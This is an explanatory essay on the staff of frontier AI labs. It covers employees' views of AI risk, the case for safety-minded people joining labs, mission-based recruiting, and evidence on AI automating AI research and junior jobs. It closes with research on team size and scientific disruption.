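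Specialists in AI risk are more worried. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI. The 44 who replied gave median estimates of 20% and 30% for two differently worded questions about existential risk. Studying the subject may have made them more worried, but people who were already worried were also more likely to study it.

There is far less evidence about frontier-lab staff. The Next Web reported that more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter in 2026 warning that development could outrun control. This shows that many staff are worried, but not what share. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or not seen the letter. Signatures can also be a poor guide to what people believe. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief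 executive. Sutskever signed it, although he had voted to remove Altman a few days earlier.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció por miedo* (2026) reports that a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Such cases, and the wider protests that *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes to elite researchers, show that not everyone at these companies thinks the risk is trivial, but they are little evidence of what employees who never talk to reporters believe.

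No published survey appears to have asked a random sample of technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek how risky they think general AI is. Surveys of researchers usually select people through their papers, so they miss engineers who train large models and never publish. They also rarely include former staff, whose answers would help to measure evaporative cooling. General surveys such as AAAI's contain few corporate researchers.

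It is plausible, but untested, that frontier-lab staff think general AI is safer than other researchers do. They may well think it is more dangerous and will arrive sooner than other researchers expect.

### Should safety-minded people work at frontier labs?

People who worry about general AI disagree strongly about whether to work for the companies building it. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that even safety researchers should stay away from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He thinks they can't invent safety methods fast enough to keep up with colleagues who are making the models larger and connecting them to more things. Some of their work also helps the company sell its products. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably removes one reason not to buy it.

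Ellen also thinks safety teams give the companies legitimacy. A lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, win over politicians and market its products. Managers can later move safety researchers to other work, and the researchers may lose perspective if they spend long hours among equally well-paid colleagues.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that lists jobs at these companies, disagreed with him in a reply to the post. It thinks working at a lab can be the best step for some people, even outside safety teams, though it advises them to take "an enormous amount of care". It argues that a careful leading project could help prevent a catastrophe, and that employees gain skills and contacts they can use elsewhere. Ellen objected that many people click on a job advertisement without reading the warnings.

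In another reply to Ellen, a commenter argued that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, the company will fill them with people who care less. The commenter thought a worried capabilities researcher might even have more influence than a safety researcher, because she sees more of what the company is building and colleagues can't dismiss her concern as part of her job.

This argument depends on how replaceable a recruit is. Suppose Nadia, a hypothetical engineer who worries about general AI, is a lab's first choice for a job, and its second choice would do 95% as much useful work. If she joins, she adds only a twentieth of one engineer's work to the lab's capabilities research. But if she takes a safety job and the second choice would be 95% as good at that too, she adds just as little to safety research. Her joining matters mainly if she would act differently from her replacement, for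 example by refusing to approve a release.

Nadia therefore has to keep her views for long enough to act on them. By the time of the release, she may have friends on the product team and several million dollars of unvested shares. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price, though early staff probably hold much of this. If she approves the release, neither she nor anyone else could easily tell whether she is right to be less worried because she has learned more about the model, or is swayed by wanting it to be safe.

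The claim that someone else would do the job is weakest for the people labs most want to hire. If only one or two thousand people can develop the largest models, as the recruiter Aaron Sines estimated, a few dozen refusals could slow a project. Ellen also wants people to consider what would happen if a whole community withdrew. One refusal does little, but if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, many people might conclude that the work was no longer respectable.

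Outside critics face a similar choice. Hashim noted in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026) that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had recently left academic jobs for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science.

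Ball's explanation was that outsiders can't see the decisions that will matter most. Hashim saw the appeal of access but compared these moves to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police, where a person's incentives may shift without anyone noticing. A critic who joins a lab also may not be free to publish what she learns there.

Recent events at Anthropic offer some support to both sides. Mynavi News reported in 2026 that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work over a few months, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, roughly "Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model by more than six weeks"). Someone who joined to do capabilities research could end up working on safety. But a company that can reassign staff this quickly could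 also move them back.

No one has followed safety-minded recruits for several years to see what effect they had or how much they themselves changed. Until someone does, the case for joining seems strongest for people who would do safety research they can publish or who could delay a dangerous release. It seems weaker for people whose job would be to sell more subscriptions and who hope to influence colleagues informally.

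### Recruiting with a mission

A lab's mission is partly a way to hire good people more cheaply. The biologists Scott Stern studied accepted lower pay to do more science, and a researcher who believes in a company's purpose may likewise accept less to work there. A mission can have this effect whether or not it is sincere, as long as recruits believe it.

Amodei attributed Anthropic's high staff retention to its mission, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. When Meta was making its largest offers in 2025, he reportedly told staff that Anthropic would not match them for a few individuals because this would be unfair to everyone else. But staff who refused Meta's offers also kept Anthropic shares that later rose enormously in value, so their refusals don't show how much money they would give up for the mission.

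The same difficulty applies to people who moved to Anthropic. In a blog post in March, Low (2026) described researchers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic after Amodei refused to secure a deal by dropping the company's limits on military use of its models. Low claimed that values had often mattered more than money to the most sought-after candidates. This may be true, but Anthropic's share price more than tripled between April and November, so these researchers could follow their values and get rich as well.

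Amodei has also tried to use recruitment to change other companies. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Fore reports that Amodei said in 2024, "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," and that it then sets up a team to do the same thing. If this works, it is one reason for safety-minded people to work at labs, because their preferences can affect even the companies they don't join.

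Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, likes the idea but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to work at Anthropic need to seem like a good cultural fit. They may therefore say they care about a safety practice when they mostly want the job, and rivals will then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Anthropic uses a culture interview to try to find out which applicants care about its mission. *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that one applicant was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about sacrificing revenue for safety. Two former employees said the question had not always been asked, though posts on the anonymous workplace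 site Blind suggest candidates were getting it in 2025.

An interview question meant to identify mission-minded candidates becomes less useful once applicants know about it. Suppose half of all candidates care mainly about the mission and half mainly about money, and that 90% of the mission-minded candidates pass the interview. If 20% of the money-minded candidates also pass, mission-minded people make up 82% of those who pass. If the coaching that some candidates pay for raises the money-minded pass rate to 60%, the mission-minded share falls to 60%.

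Candidates can fake a good interview answer about their motives more easily than they can fake a willingness to accept a low salary. Anthropic's first employees joined a new company with no product when they could have had valuable shares elsewhere, so anyone who mainly wanted money had better options. By 2026, the company's success had made its jobs among the best-paid in the industry, and joining no longer required the financial sacrifice that had discouraged people who didn't share its aims.

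### Amodei's reported worry about money

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Amodei was worried about recruits joining Anthropic for money. The story comes from Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published on 3 August. Parekh's *AI: 'Missionaries vs Mercenaries'* quotes the key sentence, which attributes the concern to "a source familiar".

This is a single anonymous source's account of a private remark, and it includes no figures. Later in August, Mills also reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, citing a source familiar with the matter. She linked to the earlier story, so this may not be independent confirmation. Eastern Eye repeated the claim and added that Anthropic had not commented publicly on the reported discussions.

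The worry is believable because Anthropic hired so many people while its shares soared. But the number of mission-minded employees could also have risen greatly. Suppose 80% of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 had joined mainly for the mission, but only half of the roughly 4,360 people it added by September 2026 did. If nobody left, the number of mission-minded employees would have grown from about 750 to 2,930, while their proportion of the staff fell from 80% to 55%. Anthropic would have far more people to do safety research, but a vote of all staff on whether to delay a profitable model would be much closer.

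## The threat of automation to researchers' own jobs

Some people may want to make money from AI now because they expect it to take their jobs later. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, would affect the labs' own staff first. Expectations about it can also affect who joins the labs before it happens.

### Joining, avoiding and slowing down

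A computer science student who expects AI to write most software by the time she is thirty could leave university to join an AI company while it still needs people, train as an electrician instead, or support a slowdown, as some lab employees have done. If many students hurry into the industry, the labs get more recruits, probably younger and less trained, and if many avoid it, the labs get fewer. Supporting a slowdown doesn't require anyone to change jobs. So even if a survey showed that students expect automation, we wouldn't know from it whether the labs gain or lose applicants.

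People can also combine these responses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Students who leave university because they expect general AI soon often have mixed motives. Forbes reported in 2025 on students who had left Harvard and MIT for this reason. One feared that AI might kill her before she graduated, which is a different motive from wanting to earn a salary before AI automates jobs.

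### A job now or a doctorate

Maya, a hypothetical graduate, can take a job at an AI company that pays w a year, or do a five-year doctorate on a stipend of s a year and then get a research job that pays W. The interest rate is r, and she thinks there is a chance h each year that AI makes the work worthless.

A dollar that she hopes to earn in t years is worth e^(−(r+h)t) to her today. Part of the reduction is ordinary interest, and the rest is the chance that the work will have lost its value by then. If she adds up all future years, the job is worth w/(r+h), and the doctorate is worth the right-hand side below divided by the same r+h. The job is therefore better when

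w > s(1 − e^(−5(r+h))) + W·e^(−5(r+h)).

Suppose the stipend is $40,000, the later salary is $400,000 and the interest rate is 5%. The table shows the lowest salary at which Maya should take the job for each value of h.

| Yearly chance that the work loses its value | Chance that it still has value after five years | The job is better if it pays more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $320,000 |
| 5% | 78% | $258,000 |
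| 15% | 47% | $172,000 |
| 30% | 22% | $103,000 |

If the company offers $200,000, Maya should do the doctorate as long as she puts the yearly chance below about 11%, and take the job if she puts it higher. Two students with the same offers and ability can therefore make opposite choices because one expects the work to last twenty years on average and the other expects seven.

The model leaves out retirement, pay rises and everything Maya likes or dislikes about research. It also assumes that she can't do the doctorate later and that her income after automation would be the same on either path, though not necessarily zero. The assumption that the chance of automation is the same every year matters more. If she were certain that both careers would end in exactly seven years, she should take any job that paid more than about $130,000, because the doctorate would leave her only two years to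 earn the higher salary.

The assumption that AI threatens both careers equally is the most likely to be wrong. A doctorate might teach Maya to choose good research questions, which AI may take longer to learn than programming. If the yearly chance of automation is 15% for the job but only 5% for the career after the doctorate, the right-hand side uses the 5% and Maya multiplies the result by (5% + 15%)/(5% + 5%), or 2. The job would then have to pay about $517,000. So automation is a reason to hurry only if the doctorate leads to work that is about as exposed as the job. The best evidence on that is what AI already does inside the labs.

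### How much AI research AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude. Its records miss some, and other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people may have typed well under a fifth of the total.

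Fortune (2026) reported that in January an Anthropic spokesperson put the share of the company's code written by AI at 70% to 90%, while Microsoft and Salesforce had put theirs at about 30%. Engineers at AI labs seem to be experiencing this change earlier than most programmers.

However, most of Claude's code at Anthropic adds to what engineers used to write rather than replacing it. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20%, from people or other software, would still be about 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Some of the extra code may not be worth much, and Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

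Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found that people give unreliable answers to such surveys, and raised the problem in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of an earlier Anthropic report.

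In September Anthropic tried to measure research work as a whole. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

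Anthropic's own models produced these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Staff who use Claude heavily may also leave more written records of that work than of in-person conversations, such as those about which project to drop. The rise is too large for this difference in records to explain fully, but nobody outside the company has published a check of the 26% figure.

OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000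 over a working year.

The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, which is weak evidence of what they achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the point that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. Agents did very little high-level planning.

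One of OpenAI's less dramatic findings is closer to evidence of replacement. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The staff who ran them kept their jobs and moved on to improving other systems, but new employees could no longer learn the work by helping to run them.

### An independent test of research ability

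Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed in ways that make a model unreliable.

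Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for AI use, and separate credits for renting chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their judgement was much worse. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats and carried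 on.

The study was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the result describes what AI could do in mid-2026 and may already be out of date.

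Anthropic's own experiment seems to contradict it. Two researchers spent a week on an AI safety problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try ideas and check whether the score rose. Kirgis's agents had no such score. The method Anthropic's agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

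How much this protects researchers' jobs depends on how much of their work can be scored. Anthropic argues that the field advances mostly through small improvements, which AI is good at, and only rarely through a new idea such as the transformer. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended.

Anthropic has also tested whether models' judgement about research is improving. It asked various models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. AI can apparently help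 catch researchers' mistakes, but replacing the researchers would probably make the work worse.

For Maya, this suggests that engineering is more exposed to automation than choosing research questions, which favours the doctorate. But researchers often learn to choose good questions by running experiments that fail, and agents now run many of those experiments.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

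Most employment data include too few AI researchers to study them separately. Students are more likely to hear about what is happening to young programmers and office workers. The main American evidence on those workers comes from payroll records.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

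The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has, than skill gained from experience.

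They avoid claiming that AI caused the gap. The table shows how their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when they allow for other differences between the occupations.

| What the estimate allows for | Change in employment at ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
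| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

With all three adjustments, the estimate's margin of error includes zero. Adjusting for education halves the estimate, which may be because something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs. The adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the sort of knowledge that degrees teach. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the results by the same researchers, reports that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

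Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the hiring of beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted such a fall when taken separately. When Lambert and Schindler analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. According to Temple University (2026), a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

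The timing gives this explanation some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2022 onwards took longer to get exposed jobs, but that the deterioration began before ChatGPT. Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, their estimate shrank by only three points.

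Both explanations may be partly right. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate written tasks, which made them easier to automate.

Studies even differ on which young people have suffered. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a large government survey, finds that the decline in employment fell on young workers without degrees, while the number of graduates in occupations exposed to AI rose. Unemployment among those graduates still went up by about half a percentage point.

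Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data and the government survey both include many customer-service and office jobs that have little in common with training a frontier model. AI work may be different. In the freelance market, demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, but demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A student who read all this might sensibly avoid ordinary programming and specialise in AI.

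### Students and junior staff

Some students may already be doing this. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, 62% of respondents reported a fall in undergraduate enrolment. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that computer science enrolment across the University of California fell by 6% that year. It rose only at the San Diego campus, which had just opened a degree in AI. But one campus is weak evidence, and students may have been reacting to layoffs at technology companies or stories about unemployed graduates, whatever caused them.

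Nobody appears to have counted how many doctoral students have left their courses because they expected AI to overtake their research. The students in the Forbes article were mostly undergraduates, and a reporter could find a few examples even if the overall dropout rate hadn't changed. A university could find out by comparing dropout rates for AI doctorates and similar courses, and by asking students who leave where they are going.

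The labs do not seem to publish how many beginners they hire either. The venture-capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that new graduates made up 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, less than half their share before the pandemic. That figure includes many jobs unrelated to general AI, and the decline began before agents could do much research.

Automation has not stopped Anthropic from hiring. Its workforce grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period in which Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to writing most of it. But the headcount can't show whether Anthropic now hires fewer juniors for each senior researcher than it would have without Claude.

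### The "permanent underclass"

Technology workers in San Francisco often voiced a stronger version of the fear in 2025, partly as a joke. They said they had only a few years to get rich before AI made human work worthless. Anyone without wealth by then would join a "permanent underclass", with no way left to earn any. An AI company is the obvious place to work for someone who believes this, because it pays in shares that should rise if AI succeeds.

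The blogger L Rudolf L gave a more careful version of the argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Today a rich person who wants something difficult done has to find talented people and persuade them to do it. If AI can do the work, money can buy the result directly, and talented people lose their main way of getting ahead. Governments may also have less reason to look after citizens whose work and taxes they no longer depend on.

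Each step is open to dispute. Wages might hold up if people remain useful alongside AI, or if customers still want a human teacher or nurse. Governments could tax the owners of AI, and in a much richer economy even a modest tax could support everyone. The word "permanent" is the hardest part to defend, since it would be accurate only if no later government ever changed the policy.

The argument is also a weaker reason to join a lab than it looks, because anyone with savings can buy shares in Google, or in Anthropic since its listing. Anthropic's early staff could do much better than outside investors because their options let them buy shares for a small fraction of the listing price. Someone who joins now gets shares at about the current price, so her advantage over an outside investor is her high salary, which she would earn whatever she believed about the future.

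The evidence that this fear leads people to AI companies consists of posts, jokes and interviews. No survey appears to have asked a representative group of lab staff about it. Whether staff sell or keep their shares wouldn't reveal much either. A person who feared losing her income might sell her shares in a tender offer to have safe savings, or keep them because they would be worth most in the future she feared. Someone who just wanted to be rich could also do either. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would have to ask applicants what they expected from AI before they chose between jobs, then see whether those who expected the worst were more willing to accept a dull or disagreeable job to get shares.

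### Why researchers automate their own work

Many researchers probably don't feel that they are abolishing their own jobs. An agent that fixes a broken training run at midnight lets a researcher go to bed. Anthropic also found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so automating the writing gave them more reviewing to do. But one employee, in a comment that Anthropic published, said that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

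Shares give staff a further reason to accept the automation of their own work. Suppose Maya took the job and now earns $300,000 and owns $2 million of her employer's shares. If the company automates its research, doubles in value and no longer needs her, she gains $2 million, or nearly seven years' pay before tax. Her shares insure her against losing her job, but a recent recruit would be poorly insured because most of the recruit's shares wouldn't have vested. Senior staff who joined early are the best insured, and they tend to be the people who decide how far to automate research.

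Competition between companies also pushes them to automate research. Suppose two labs would each be worth $500 billion if neither automated its research. If only one does, its value rises to $700 billion and the other's falls to $250 billion. If both do, they spend heavily to keep up with each other and are each worth $450 billion. Each lab is better off automating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says that a pause by one lab would mostly change which company is ahead.

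Researchers face similar pressure inside each company. At OpenAI, where the median researcher uses hundreds of dollars of AI a day, someone who insisted on doing everything by hand would look slow.

A researcher who objects also has little to gain by refusing to work. If her refusal delayed the automation of her $300,000-a-year job by one day, she would gain about $820 in salary, and she could lose the job immediately. If a thousand researchers refused together and delayed it by three years, each would keep $900,000 in salary. But each would do better still if she kept working while the other 999 refused, and the company would be looking for replacements.

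Even a company-wide restriction may only move the work elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI required staff to run its Astra model in more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall.

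## The size, structure and membership of the teams

AI agents now write most of the code at some frontier labs, but the labs have kept hiring people. A larger staff can do more kinds of work at once, but keeping everyone informed takes longer.

### Why large groups are hard to coordinate

In a group of n people, each person could talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

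n(n − 1)/2.

The table shows the number of pairs in groups of three sizes, and how long each person would spend talking if every pair spoke for five minutes a week.

| People | Pairs | Time per person each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 4 hours |
| 500 | 124,750 | about 42 hours |

No company of 500 people has everyone talk to everyone else, which would involve 124,750 pairs. If the company divides its staff into 50 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, to each other, there are 2,250 pairs within teams and 1,225 pairs of leaders. The total is 3,475 pairs, less than 3% of the original number.

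The drawback is that news has to pass through the leaders. Suppose an engineer notices that some of the training data is duplicated. She tells her team leader, who mentions it to the head of testing. One of his staff has spent a week on a strange result that the duplicates would explain, but he doesn't realise this.

Apple added a layer of managers to its AI model team in 2025, after Ruoming Pang left for Meta. Most of the team's 50 to 60 people had reported directly to Pang, according to Segye Ilbo. Apple put them under several managers, who reported to his successor, Zhifeng Chen. Meeting 55 people for half an hour each week takes more than 27 hours, so the change probably made Chen's job easier. It also put a manager between most researchers and the person making the decisions.

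### Why large models need many people

A frontier lab has to collect and clean data, write training software, keep tens of thousands of chips running and test the resulting model. Suppose each of these four jobs takes ten people three months. Ten people doing them in turn would need a year, but forty people could finish in three months if the jobs were independent.

In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) hoped to divide work on general AI among many groups in this way, once they had defined problems that could be worked on separately. The work of training a large model can only partly be divided like this. The testers need a model to test, and everyone may have to go back to the data after a bad result. Forty people would therefore take longer than three months, though still much less than a year.

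The credit lists on AI papers have grown much longer. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and 31 wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. OpenAI credited more than 200 people in its GPT-4 report in 2023, and Google listed more than 3,000 in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5.

These lists are a poor measure of team size because each company decides whom to credit. They also describe different kinds of work. "Attention Is All You Need" proposed a design, the transformer, whereas the Gemini team built a family of products. OpenAI grouped its GPT-4 credits under headings such as pretraining, vision, evaluation and deployment, and many of those people would have had no reason to work on the model's basic design.

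DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model alarmed its American rivals in January 2025, is often given as an example of what a small team can do. Its report on V3, the model R1 was built on, lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. That is small compared with Google but much larger than the group that wrote the transformer paper. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that one of the company's main changes to the transformer began as a young researcher's own idea, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

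### Zuckerberg's case for small teams

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that he had become a little more convinced that small teams of very talented people were best for frontier research. In the transcript (Meta, 2025), he said hundreds or thousands of people could work productively on Instagram, Facebook or the advertising system, because each could run tests without understanding the whole. For research on superintelligence, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

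An engineer working on advertisements can change one thing, show it to 1% of users and count the clicks. A lab can afford only a few very large training runs, and changes that help separately may do harm together. A team considering 20 changes to a model has 190 pairs that could conflict. Someone who understands the data, the design and the chips may spot a conflict before the company spends $100 million on a training run.

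Zuckerberg also wanted each researcher to have more compute. A company with 100,000 chips for research can give each researcher 2,000 if the team has 50 people, but only 200 if it has 500. A new hire may therefore slow her colleagues down by taking some of their chips.

He gave the investors no figures comparing small teams with large ones. The argument also helped to justify Meta's enormous offers to a few researchers, when its finance chief, Susan Li, expected pay to be the second-largest source of cost growth in 2026. A research group at Meta can stay small partly because other employees build its data centres, negotiate its contracts and put its models into products.

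### Do small teams have more original ideas?

The best-known evidence for small teams comes from research on science as a whole. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed about 42 million scientific articles published between 1954 and 2014, along with American patents and GitHub software projects, in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). *Nature* published a later version in 2019.

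They wanted to distinguish work that starts something new from work that improves on what already exists. For each paper, they looked at all the later papers that cited it or any of its references. Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the original paper, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is

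D = (F − B)/(F + B + R).

If F is 50, B is 20 and R is 30, then D is 0.3. The index is 1 if everyone cites the paper without citing the work it drew on, and −1 if everyone cites both. For software, Wu and colleagues counted copying another project's code as a citation.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older, less popular ideas than large teams did, and waited longer for recognition.

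Some of this difference comes from what large teams work on. A particle accelerator needs hundreds of people, whereas one person can write a theoretical paper. But when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for the papers' subject, nearly two-thirds of the difference remained.

### The argument over the disruption index

The index is seriously flawed because it depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and each has a 5% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the paper has five references, about 23 of the later papers will cite at least one of them. If it has 30, about 79 will. If we leave out papers that cite only the references, the index falls from about 0.55 with five references to about −0.57 with 30, although the paper is no less original.

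Large teams cite more references. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this accounts for most of small teams' advantage in disruption. Across about 47 million papers, they found that the average disruption index becomes negative at about 11 references and is lowest at about 30.

They then randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until teams of every size had about as many references per paper as single authors. Disruption now rose with team size. They acknowledge that this doesn't identify a causal effect, because deleting references also changes which later papers the index counts.

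Huang and Xie also devised a measure that calculates the index for each reference separately and averages the results, so a long reference list no longer automatically lowers the score. On this measure, larger teams were more disruptive in all four scientific domains and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

Huang and Xie tested the new measure on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes, and found that it separated these from ordinary papers better than the old index did. But a prize is evidence that a paper was important, and an important paper need not be disruptive. One of the papers Wu and colleagues gave as an example of developing existing ideas reported an experiment for which Wolfgang Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics. A measure could therefore do well on Huang and Xie's test by detecting importance rather than disruption.

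Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had already defended the original result. They reported that small teams remained more disruptive after allowing for the date and the number of references and citations. They also warned that counting only the first five years of citations can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' ideas take longer to catch on. This short window probably doesn't explain Huang and Xie's result, which held when they counted 30 years of citations for older papers.

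The disruption index is weak support for keeping an AI team small, because the two groups disagree even about the direction of the effect. The support would be weak even if Wu and colleagues were right about science in general, since engineering and computing were the only consistent exceptions to their pattern. This may be because their data covered journals, and these fields publish mainly at conferences.

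Nobody can cite an idea that frontier labs keep secret, so the index misses much of what these labs do. A list of authors may also leave out people whose work the research depended on. Ten people at Google could write a paper using chips and software that hundreds of their colleagues maintain, and the study would count them as a team of ten.

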